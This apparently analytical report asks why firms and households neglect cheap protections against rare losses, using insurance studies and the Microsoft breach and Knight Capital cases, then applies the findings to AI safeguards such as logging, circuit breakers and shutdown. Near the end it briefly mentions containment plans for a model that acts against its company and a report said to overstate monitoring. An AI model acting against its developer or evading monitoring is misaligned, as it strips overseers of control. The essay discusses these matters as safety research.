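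But average demand can hide a split between people. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the experimenters raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. Practice may have had little chance to remove it, because someone facing a separate 1% risk in each of 50 rounds has about a 60% chance of never suffering the loss.

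Suppose that half of a group bids nothing for insurance worth 40 cents and the other half bids $1.20. The average bid of 60 cents suggests strong demand, but at a price of 45 cents half the group would go uninsured. A survey that reported only companies' average spending on AI safeguards could similarly hide the companies that spend nothing.

The split also persists at higher stakes. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports that in an experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss, many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

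### Learning from experience

In most of these experiments, the participants knew the exact odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to infer the odds from what has happened so far. An experiment with 156 students in California examined how people do this. The students owned imaginary properties worth $30, each with either a 5% or a 15% chance of disaster per year. They did not know which, and had to judge from the record of past disasters.

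In one part of the experiment, each student saw 19 years of history for each of eight properties and decided once whether to insure it. In the other, the student went through 50 years with one property and could buy insurance from year 20 onwards. After similar records of disasters, students insured 8 to 10 percentage points less often when they had gone through the years one at a time. They also tended to repeat their previous choice, even when the analysis accounted for what they had learned since. When a hazard is rare, this inertia makes people less likely to protect themselves, because most make their first decision before they have suffered a loss.

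Other results were more reassuring. Between year 20 and year 50, the share of students with insurance fell from 44% to 27% among those with safer properties and rose from 57% to 64% among those with riskier ones. Recent disasters did not affect students' choices more than older ones did. Going without insurance was usually not a mistake, because for 124 of the students it cost $7.50 and was worth $2.25 on average.

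Telling people the odds may not help much once they have experience of their own. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites evidence that people who make repeated decisions and see the results ignore the probabilities they were given.

### Protection that depends on others

The model of interdependent security in the previous section implies that linked firms should mostly either all adopt protection or all go without it. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, tested this with 95 students at the University of Colorado. In the basic version, seven players each received 30 cents a round and might lose 24 of them. Protection cost 4 cents. It reduced the buyer's chance of loss and, to a lesser extent, everyone else's.

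If none of the other six players paid, a player could expect to end the round with 16.9 cents by paying and 20.4 cents by not paying. If all seven paid, each could expect 24.1 cents. Paying was worthwhile only if at least five of the other six also paid. As in the model, it was therefore stable for all to pay or for none to pay, and everyone preferred that all pay.

Across this version of the game and two others with subsidies, everyone paid or nobody paid in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds, and the groups did not move toward either outcome over time. Players without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it after a chance loss, but whether paying would have been the better choice in the previous round made no detectable difference. Halving the price of protection raised the share of players who paid by about 26 percentage points.

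This counts against the prediction that linked parties move together, at least where they must guess what the others will do. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also found that groups usually failed to coordinate when everyone decided at once. Groups did better when players could act one after another, in an order they settled themselves. Players also invested more often when their own investment could prevent the largest single threat to them. Companies can publish what they have done or sign contracts with each other, so they may coordinate better than students playing for cents.

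Rarity seems to matter more when protection depends on others. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues paired participants for ten rounds at a time and let each choose whether to pay for protection. If either went without, both might suffer the same loss. Going without was always cheaper for the individual, but both did better if both paid. At the end, the experimenters paid one randomly chosen pair its winnings, which averaged about $25 a person.

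Participants paid 25 to 29 percentage points more often when failing to pay made a loss certain than when it led to a 40% chance of loss. In the versions with chance losses, where expected costs were nearly equal, participants paid about 16 points more often when the chance of loss was 60% than when it was 20%. Kunreuther and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a loss prompts people to invest and that people lose less often when the chance is low. Their examples of interdependent risk include the divisions of a firm, any of which might bankrupt the whole company by skimping on precautions.

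### What homeowners knew

In the 1970s, a team led by Howard Kunreuther interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. About half had insurance against the hazard. According to Kunreuther and Slovic, many did not know they could buy such insurance or were wrong about its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do.

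This fits Kunreuther and Pauly's theory that the effort of finding out the odds deters people from buying insurance. But ignorance can also result from not buying it, since someone who has never considered a policy has no reason to learn its terms. Some homeowners did have definite figures for the premium and the expected damage, yet their choices often contradicted the standard theory of rational choice, so making the information easier to get would not have been enough for them.

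People in both the survey and the experiments said they preferred not to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic found this understandable, because anyone who worried about every remote threat would get nothing else done. People also regarded insurance as an investment that pays off when they make a claim, so premiums for a flood that never came seemed wasted. A manager might likewise see a shutdown mechanism that nobody has needed for five years as a waste.

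### Buying after a flood and letting the policy lapse

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracks flood-insurance purchases in communities across the United States over 18 years, before and after 643 large floods. The price of flood insurance hardly changes after a flood, so a jump in purchases suggests that residents have changed their minds about the risk.

The share of residents with flood insurance rose after a flood, peaked at 9% above its earlier level and then declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. Even the peak was modest, equal to about nine more policies in a town that had 100 before the flood.

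Even so, the jump in insurance purchases after a flood is puzzling, because one more flood adds little information about the risk. Most communities already have decades of flood records and maps showing where each property lies in relation to the flood plain. Purchases also rose in towns that stayed dry but shared local television stations with a flooded town, by about a third as much as in the flooded towns. The rise was just as large when the flooded town had a very different history of floods, which made its flood less informative about the dry town's own risk.

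The decline could reflect the amnesia that Kunreuther and Meyer describe, people moving house, or both. Newcomers who rely on what they have seen since they arrived would underestimate the risk without having forgotten anything. Gallagher found that purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, and that a model based on county migration rates could reproduce the observed pattern. The data do not record whether households cancelled their policies because they had moved, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the decline is due to forgetting.

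*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked individual policies and found that new ones typically lasted only two to four years. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, about half after two years and 20% after eight. Moving house explains only part of this decline. About 16% of Americans had changed residence in the previous year, but the median stay in a home was five to six years, well above the median life of a policy.

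Some lapses may reflect weak enforcement more than the homeowner's view of the risk. The law requires flood insurance for many mortgages in high-risk zones. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues point out that a bank asks for proof when it issues the loan but may never check again, which could explain the large drop after the first year.

One study found that households in high-risk zones kept their flood insurance no longer than households elsewhere, which suggests that people pay little attention to the official risk. *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*, from Resources, reports longer retention where risk is higher and purchase is compulsory, but does not show whether the risk or the legal requirement kept people insured.

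Households with a small claim in their first year kept their insurance longer than those with no claim, as one would expect if people see insurance as an investment. Those with a very large claim dropped it sooner. Some may have left a ruined house, and others may have assumed that a second flood was unlikely after the first.

### Flood insurance below its expected cost

People who soon drop their insurance are not necessarily making a mistake, because insurance normally costs more than it pays out. Gallagher reports that the federal programme charges most homeowners 30% to 40% more than its estimate of their expected damage, to cover its expenses. A household with ample savings could sensibly decline insurance at that price.

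Wagner (2020), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that flood insurance was a much better deal in the riskiest areas. Wagner linked houses, policies and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017. In the high-risk flood zones, premiums averaged only about two-thirds of homeowners' expected payouts. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different places and periods, and Wagner's includes Hurricane Katrina and several other very costly storms. But the case that homeowners underinsure is much stronger on the high-risk coast than in the country as a whole.

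At that rate, a homeowner whose policy would pay out an average of $900 a year would be charged about $600. More than 40% of homeowners in these zones still had no flood insurance. Wagner estimated what people would pay by comparing demand for insurance on older and newer houses as laws passed in 2012 and 2014 raised premiums for the older ones. Only about half of homeowners would pay the full $900. Risk-averse people should be willing to pay more than that, since the policy also protects them from a ruinous loss. Of the household findings, this comes closest to evidence of private underadoption.

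Where building rules required new houses to have raised foundations, the insurer's costs were 31% lower, and demand for insurance at the same price was 25% lower. Many homeowners evidently understood that a raised house needs less insurance, even if they undervalued insurance in general.

### Why laboratory and field results clash

Experimenters and field researchers have asked partly different questions. The experimenters compare demand for insurance against rare losses with demand for insurance against common ones, while Wagner, in the field, compares demand with cost. People can prefer to insure against rare losses and still buy too little insurance. In Theil's experiment, insurance against the rarest loss attracted the most buyers, yet 40% of students turned down insurance that any risk-averse person should have accepted.

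Findings still conflict somewhat when studies address the same question. Economists found that customers of a German insurer preferred insurance against bicycle theft to insurance against floods, even after allowing for the expected loss from each. Participants showed the opposite preference with their $60.

The evidence is mostly against the most familiar explanation, which is that homeowners, unlike participants in experiments, count on the government to rescue them. Congress did provide about $88 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina, in 2009 prices, but much disaster aid goes to public bodies. Gallagher notes that residents mostly receive low-interest loans and cash for temporary expenses, which are poor substitutes for insurance. In the 1970s survey, a surprisingly large number of uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid. Wagner also found that expected bail-outs could not explain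 the low demand.

Participants in experiments also pay with money they have just received, while households pay out of their wages. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues observe that a family living from one payday to the next may have to choose between flood insurance and new tyres. This could explain why many individual households let a policy lapse, but Wagner found that difficulty borrowing did not explain low demand across the high-risk zones.

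Homeowners may also doubt that an insurer will pay. In the $60 experiment, participants could watch the experimenter draw the ball and settled up in the same session, whereas a homeowner may wait ten years to make a claim and then argue over the damage. The federal government backs the flood programme, so homeowners are unlikely to fear that the insurer will go bankrupt. Fear of a disputed claim is more plausible, but researchers cannot detect it from purchase records.

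Some homeowners may be right to think they have little to lose from a flood. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* finds that homeowners whose equity is a small share of their home's value buy less flood insurance. If a flood wrecks the house, they can default and leave much of the loss with the lender. Insurance purchases rose and fell with house prices during the US housing boom and bust, as this explanation would predict.

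The best-supported explanation is that experimenters state the odds and ask for a decision, while homeowners have to notice the risk and look into it themselves. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* reports that the participants in Kunreuther and Pauly's hurricane experiment, most of whom chose rationally, knew both the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do. Homeowners in the 1970s survey often lacked both figures. Wagner also concludes that underestimating the flood risk seems to be an important cause of low demand.

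Ambiguous probabilities probably don't deter people from insuring against rare losses. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, fewer participants refused to pay anything when the experimenters left the probabilities ambiguous, and those willing to pay offered more. But the participants had been told about the risk and asked to make an offer, while many homeowners never get as far as considering insurance.

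Better information would still leave some people uninsured. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2019) studied owners of repeatedly flooded properties, which accounted for 1% of policies but 25% to 30% of claims. When Congress began to phase out their subsidies, about a quarter cancelled their insurance, although premiums were still below the expected payouts. These owners must have known that their properties could flood. Similarly, the people who bid nothing in McClelland and colleagues' experiment knew the exact odds and dismissed them.

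### From households to companies

Insurance pays out after a loss, whereas logging or access control makes the loss smaller or less likely. Much of the household evidence therefore applies poorly to AI safeguards. Insurance priced at its expected payout is worth buying only for someone who is risk-averse, so a large company that could absorb the loss may have no reason to buy it. A safeguard that passes the expected-loss test is worth having even for such a company. Wagner's homeowners, who turned down protection priced below its expected value, are a more useful comparison than uninsured households in general.

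Expert staff should at least know what safeguards exist. Many homeowners did not know that flood insurance was available, but a security engineer certainly knows about backups and permission settings. A company can also pay people to think about unlikely hazards, something busy households avoid doing. Training may improve judgement too. In an earlier study that Theil reviews, the layout of the questions changed most students' choices about insurance but made little difference to a group that had studied the economics of risk. This is slight evidence, since the students were answering a questionnaire about imaginary losses.

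Experts need data to estimate a risk, however. Many homeowners misjudged their flood risk even though they had flood maps and decades of records. A company that deployed its first AI agents last year has a short history of failures, and its agents may change before that history is long enough to be useful. Its staff will therefore know much more about the safeguard than about how likely a failure is.

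A mail survey of American corn and soybean farmers suggests that low demand for insurance is not limited to inexperienced buyers. The typical farmer would pay only about as much for crop insurance as the subsidized price, which is often half the expected payout or less. Relative to its fair price, farmers valued insurance least where losses were most likely, so neglect of rare events cannot be the whole reason. The survey does not establish that the farmers were wrong, since they might have had other protection, such as savings or a second crop.

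Even a company that understands a risk has limited attention to give it. An engineer who knows the danger of an untested backup may have to persuade an executive who has 20 other requests to consider and who may treat unlikely hazards much as a homeowner does. In a company, a safeguard can also delay the product team while benefiting the legal department. Households have no equivalent division, so the flood studies cannot test whether conflict inside a firm keeps safeguards out.

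The evidence on lapses probably applies to some safeguards more than others. Flood insurance ends unless someone pays for another year, whereas a log usually keeps running until someone switches it off, so inertia may protect logging after the first decision. Test restores of backups, shutdown drills and reviews of what each AI agent can access all require someone to act again, so these tasks are the most likely to lapse. If migration explains much of the decline Gallagher found, staff turnover may matter more than forgetting, and written records would help only if new staff read them.

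News of another organization's failure could affect companies much as television coverage of a nearby flood affects homeowners. Companies might tighten their controls after a well-publicized AI incident elsewhere, whether or not they use agents in the same way, and relax them over the next few years. Expert staff should be better than homeowners at judging whether the incident is relevant. But the publicity may also finally get them a budget, so even an irrelevant incident could lead the company to buy a sensible safeguard.

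The findings on home equity apply most directly to AI safeguards. An owner with a large mortgage and a start-up with few assets can both leave part of the loss from a disaster to others, so either may refuse to pay for protection even if they understand the risk. More expertise might even make the start-up less willing to pay, because its advisers could tell it exactly how much of the loss would fall on others.

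## Field studies of firms that left cheap safeguards unused

Companies have more money and expertise than households, and most large ones use basic security measures. But many companies turn down investments that would pay for themselves in little more than a year, and some well-funded organizations have lacked a log or a stop button when they needed one. The best measurements come from two studies of ordinary factory technology, where researchers knew roughly what an investment cost and saved. The evidence on logging, access control, rollback and shutdown mechanisms comes mainly from surveys and two official investigations, so it is harder to tell whether organizations were wrong to go without them.

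### Energy savings that factories turned down

The US government has offered free energy audits to small and medium-sized manufacturers since 1976. A team of engineering students and professors visits the factory, recommends changes, and estimates what each would cost and save. Six to nine months later, the team phones to ask which changes the managers have made. In *Information programs for technology adoption*, Anderson and Newell (2004) analysed 38,920 recommendations made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000.

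The average project cost $7,400 and would save about $5,600 a year. The average payback period, the time for savings to cover the cost, was 1.29 years. Plants adopted only 53% of the projects. Managers are very unlikely to have overlooked the rest, because an engineer had listed them in a report. Neglect of rare events doesn't explain the refusals either, because energy savings appear on every bill.

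Managers responded to costs and savings. Anderson and Newell estimate that adoption fell from about 70% for projects that paid back almost at once to about 30% for those that took nine years. But managers wanted their money back quickly, and the median plant would not accept a payback longer than about 1.2 years. A plant with that limit would refuse to spend $13,000 on a machine that saved $10,000 a year for ten years, although those savings are worth about $61,000 at a discount rate of 10%.

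About 79% of the plants had a payback limit below two years, so most would have rejected the shutdown mechanism in the earlier example of myopia, which cost $600,000 and saved $250,000 a year. Managers gave more weight to the initial cost than to the savings. A 10% higher cost reduced the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while 10% higher savings raised it by 0.6 points. In other surveys, manufacturers said they apply similar limits to all investments, so they may reject a safeguard even if nobody opposes safety.

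Some of the refusals were probably sensible. Changes to a plant's operations, such as new maintenance schedules, were the cheapest type of project and paid back in less than a year on average, yet plants adopted only half of them. Anderson and Newell suggest that some of these changes may have required halting production temporarily, a cost the auditors' estimates left out. Drills for a shutdown mechanism have the same hidden cost because they interrupt a working system.

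The auditors may also have overestimated the savings. Earlier studies found that utility-run energy programmes typically delivered 50% to 80% of the predicted savings. If a project delivered only half, a payback period of 1.2 years would become 2.4 years. That is still a return of about 40% a year on equipment that lasts ten years, so overestimated savings alone cannot justify most of the refusals.

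The managers' explanations leave it unclear whether they rejected projects for economic reasons or because of problems inside the firm. Up to 93% of the rejected projects had a reason that could be economic, and up to 82% had one that could reflect bureaucracy or other internal problems. The categories overlap because many answers were vague. The most common answer, at 27%, was that the plant was still considering the project. The size of the outlay may also matter, because many firms require approval from a central capital budget for projects above about $10,000. A plant manager who wants a $12,000 project may have to compete with every other department for the money, however quickly the project would pay back.

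The study has no comparison group of plants without audits, so it cannot show how many of the changes the plants would have made anyway. The plants had also asked for an audit, which suggests they were more interested in saving energy than most. Perkins and Maxwell, in *Energy audit impacts delivering sustained savings*, report adoption above 65% in a different US programme, among customers who received more detailed audits. Better information may have persuaded some customers, or those who wanted a detailed audit may have been keener from the start. Either way, many firms still said no after someone else had paid for the assessment. Publishing assessments of AI safeguards would therefore probably help, but the expense of an assessment is only part of the problem.

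### Football makers and their staff

A profitable technology can also fail because the people who have to use it would lose money. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, tested this in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan where many firms make footballs. Workers cut the balls' hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a way to cut them with less waste and gave the technology to a randomly chosen group of firms.

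Nearly all the firms stood to gain, yet few had adopted the technology after 15 months. The researchers suspected that pay was the reason. Firms typically paid their cutters and printers by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. A cutter who finished 10% fewer pieces while learning would earn 10% less, and the owner would keep all the savings on material.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the technology. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they knew how to use it. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. According to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, another summary of the trial, adoption was not systematically related to the ability of staff and managers, the size of the firm or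 the quality of its footballs.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that conflict inside a firm can prevent it from adopting a useful technology, because the researchers changed the staff's incentives and observed the effect. But owners who saw an employee demonstrate the method successfully also learned that it worked, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of better incentives from that of better information. An owner could have got the same result by paying two months' wages, so presumably most owners either did not know why their staff were reluctant or doubted that the technology was worth the trouble.

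The closest equivalent for AI would be a bonus for engineers who restore a database from its backup, or stop a running agent, while a manager watches. It might have less effect than in Sialkot, because salaried engineers don't lose pay when a safeguard slows their work. The football makers also stood to save steadily on materials, whereas the benefit of a safeguard against a rare failure is much harder for an owner to see, even after the staff have learned to use it.

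### Access control and the second login step

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that 47% of UK businesses used the two-factor version in late 2025, up from 40% a year earlier. The figure was 43% among micro businesses, which have fewer than ten staff, and 90% among large ones.

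Businesses adopted other basic measures more often. About 73% restricted administrator rights to particular people, and 74% backed up their data to a cloud service. Inconvenience may not be the main reason for the difference. A second login step takes up every user's time, while a backup can run without interrupting anyone, but 74% of businesses also had rules requiring strong passwords, which staff find annoying too.

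The difference in safeguard use between large and small businesses fits the idea that learning about a safeguard takes a lot of effort. When DSIT's interviewers asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, about 39% of those they reached at large businesses were IT directors, managers or technicians, while only 3% at micro businesses had a specific IT role. However, large businesses also have more to lose from a break-in, and their customers may insist on stronger protection, so the difference does not prove that small businesses are uninformed.

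The evidence of ignorance is more direct for insurance. Among businesses without cyber insurance, 39% said one reason was that they had not been aware of it, and only 13% said that they did not need it or saw no relevant risk. Similarly, many homeowners in the 1970s survey did not know that they could buy flood insurance. DSIT did not publish equivalent reasons for going without multi-factor authentication, which is much more familiar than cyber insurance to anyone who uses online banking.

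Optimism may also play a part. BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian businesses overconfident about withstanding cyber attack survey shows* (2025) reported on a survey by the Insurance Bureau of Canada, an insurers' trade body, in which 48% of small and medium-sized businesses thought they were vulnerable to a cyber attack or data breach, but only 6% of them believed it would happen to them. A business can consistently hold both views if it thinks an attack is unlikely. But separate research by the Business Development Bank of Canada found that about 73% of small businesses had already had a cyber security incident. This suggests optimism but doesn't prove it, because many of those incidents may have been minor.

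For a very small business, going without a second login step may be reasonable. Among UK businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and three-quarters put the cost at £200 or less. If the extra step takes each of eight employees one minute per working day, it uses about 30 hours a year, or £600 at £20 an hour, which is more than most breaches cost. Going without is harder to justify if employees only have to log in once a week, or if one break-in could ruin the firm. DSIT warns that rare, very expensive incidents are hard to measure in a survey of this size, and they may account for much of the expected loss.

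A business may also skip a safeguard because it has a good substitute. One large transport and storage company told the interviewers that it chose not to buy cyber insurance because it was investing in faster recovery, which this report calls rollback. That could well be the better choice, provided the company tests its recovery, but a survey that counted only insurance would record it as unprotected.

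Safeguards that someone has to renew sometimes lapsed, as they did among homeowners. In one year, the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. Both returned to about their levels of two years earlier. DSIT surveys a different sample of businesses each time, so some of the fall may reflect who took part, but the figures still suggest that firms can let such safeguards lapse.

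The survey relies on self-reports and counts any use of two-factor authentication, so a firm that uses it for email but protects its customer database with only a password counts as a user. The figures also do not separate firms that chose two-factor authentication from those whose supplier enrolled them automatically. A more informative result for AI may be that only 24% of the businesses using, adopting or considering it had any security practices to manage its risks. But some of these businesses had not started using AI, so they may have had nothing to protect.

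### The logs that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft's online email service and read the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They had obtained a digital signing key, which they used to forge the credentials that the service accepts as proof of identity. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private-sector experts, attributed the attack to a group linked to China.

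The State Department discovered the intrusion. The department had bought a premium licence that included a log of each time someone opened a mailbox's messages, and its security staff had written a rule to flag unusual access. On June 16 the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft then identified the 21 other affected organizations.

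Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft first said the hackers took data on June 21, but records it supplied later showed that they had had access since June 6. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for the department, but it had never collected the earlier records, so nobody could recover them. British investigators had the same difficulty when they tried to check Microsoft's account of what the hackers had done.

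Price is an obvious explanation. According to Creative Collaboration's *Microsoft to stop locking vital security logs behind $57-per-user monthly plan* (2023), companies could get the detailed logs in a plan that cost $57 per user per month. That comes to about $6.8 million a year for an organization with 10,000 users. The logs themselves cost less than this, because the plan included many other services and customers would have been paying for a basic plan anyway. But a customer who wanted only the logs had to buy the whole plan.

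Some customers were probably right not to pay for this log. The board heard that few organizations analysed it in detail, because it is enormous, and that smaller ones would find it difficult to do so. The State Department's rule drew on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes. An organization without staff who had such experience would have paid for a log that nobody read, although it would still have been useful to investigators after the breach.

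The logs were also underused because neither Microsoft nor any single customer bore all the losses they could prevent. The State Department's purchase helped 21 other organizations that had not paid for it, so each customer had less reason to buy the logs than their total value justified. Microsoft was the only party that could give the logs to everyone, but much of the harm from an undetected breach fell on its customers. The board concluded that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs and should keep them for at least six months by default.

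Microsoft had already promised customers wider security logs at no extra cost in July 2023, shortly after it disclosed the breach, but the change took more than a year. In October 2023, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) reported that the log that had exposed the hackers would not reach standard customers until September 2024, although Microsoft was already doubling the time it kept standard logs to 180 days. Microsoft later told customers that the rollout would run from late June to mid-September 2024. US federal agencies got the logs earlier. Microsoft switched them on automatically in the agencies' accounts, according to CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* notes that paying customers kept some advantages, including longer storage.

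For federal agencies, Microsoft removed the charge for logs and changed the default at the same time, so a rise in the share of customers with logs would not show that price had been the obstacle. Customers who get free logs also still need someone to read them. The case is a single breach, and it came to light because one victim had the logs. Nobody knows how many organizations bought the same logs and never caught anything, so we can't tell from this case how much the average customer would have gained.

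Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the signing key, but nine months after the discovery it still did not know, partly because it did not have the necessary logs. The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority, partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft did not. Neither price nor lack of expertise can explain the missing logs.

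The same investigation shows how a safeguard can be dropped for a good reason and never restored. Microsoft used to replace these signing keys by hand, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. It paused this in 2021 because the process had led to a major outage. But Microsoft had no automated way to replace the keys and no alert to tell staff when one was getting old, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

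### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes in detail what went wrong.

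The fault was in the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated its software over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the signal that had once activated this function, so orders carrying the signal activated it there. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the function. On August 1 the server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

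Knight had time to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The necessary information existed, as it did in the logs that few of Microsoft's customers analysed, but nobody was responsible for acting on it.

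When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing stopped the orders, because Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent them. The screen did not display the limit, so the person watching had to know it already. Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause.

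Knight then suspected the new software and rolled it back on the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. Those servers still had the old function, and incoming orders began to activate it there too. A rollback helps only if the earlier state was safe, and this one restored a state that contained the fault. Even a perfect rollback would not have undone the trades Knight had already made.

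One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic stop for certain strategies, which halted trading when gains or losses passed a limit. Knight therefore knew how to build one, but it seems not to have considered that this particular system could fail in this way.

An earlier loss had given Knight reason to think about such failures. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever the cause. Addressing one hazard at a time in this way fits the bias that Kunreuther and Meyer call simplification.

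Harm to outsiders is a weaker explanation here than in the Microsoft case. Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, and those stocks' prices moved by more than 10%. But some other traders got better prices while others got worse ones, and Knight itself lost $460 million. Suppose an automatic stop would have cost Knight $500,000 a year, including business lost to false alarms, and would have prevented nearly all of such a loss. It would have been worth buying if the yearly chance of the failure was above about 1 in 920. After the events of October 2011, it would have been hard to argue that the chance was much lower. Having a second technician check the update would have cost far less, and the SEC says it could have prevented the whole episode. This is the clearest example of private underadoption among the cases here, although the missing check is easier to identify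 in hindsight.

The law already required better controls than Knight had. An SEC rule whose main requirements took effect in July 2011 required brokers to have systems that block mistaken orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Before the deadline, Knight's compliance staff met the business and technology teams and concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed each one worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the required annual certificate. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he had not noticed.

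Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost, so a larger fine would probably have given Knight little more reason to be careful. An inspector who asked the staff to stop the order system during a test might have achieved more, because they could not have passed by listing controls.

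The order is better evidence of which controls were missing than of why they were missing. It does not report whether anyone at Knight had asked for an automatic stop, or whether a manager had refused to pay for one. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case came to the SEC's attention because of a disaster, and brokers that avoided one by following the rule would not appear in such an order. The order therefore can't show how often the rule worked at other firms, but Knight's failure does show that a firm can have a legal duty to install a safeguard, believe it has complied, and still lack the safeguard.

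## Outside assessments of safeguards at AI companies

Most outsiders who grade AI companies' safety practices give them low marks. Most graders see mainly what a company has published, so a low mark may mean that a safeguard is missing or only that the company has not described it. Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that Anthropic's public report made its monitoring look better than it was, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the report.

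### Grades based on public documents

Guidelight AI Standards assessed several of the safeguards directly in August 2026, rating Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from 0 to 5 on six practices. It counted only what the companies had disclosed publicly. They scored higher on logging than on gated actions (steps an agent can take only after approval), circuit breakers (which halt an agent automatically when something goes wrong) and containment plans. A containment plan sets out in writing which of a model's permissions a company will withdraw, and when it will take the model offline, if the model acts against the company.

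Conflict inside the firm would produce this pattern, since logging delays people least, but logging is also easier to write about. A company can announce that it keeps records without admitting that its own model might turn against it, but it is hard to write a containment plan without admitting this.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more companies and many more topics. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, had a panel of outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for the three areas most relevant to safeguards and disclosure.

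| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
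| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The top three companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which concerns preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. General secrecy therefore can't explain their low marks, though they may still be secretive about particular subjects. For example, a company can publish long reports on its models' abilities without explaining how it would shut a model down.

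The overall grade is a poor measure of the four safeguards, because the index also covers other areas, including governance and current harms. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, reviewers treated companies' growing military ties as a risk under current harms. If the six areas count equally, and so do the four indicators within existential safety, a company that went from no marks to full marks on one of those indicators would gain about 0.17 points on a four-point scale. That is less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company could build an excellent shutdown mechanism and keep the same overall grade.

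Changes in the grades are also hard to interpret. Since the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. A company can weaken a commitment without removing a safeguard. For example, it might drop a promise to pause training under certain conditions but keep all its logs and stop buttons, although its staff would have less reason to use them.

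### Promises and frameworks

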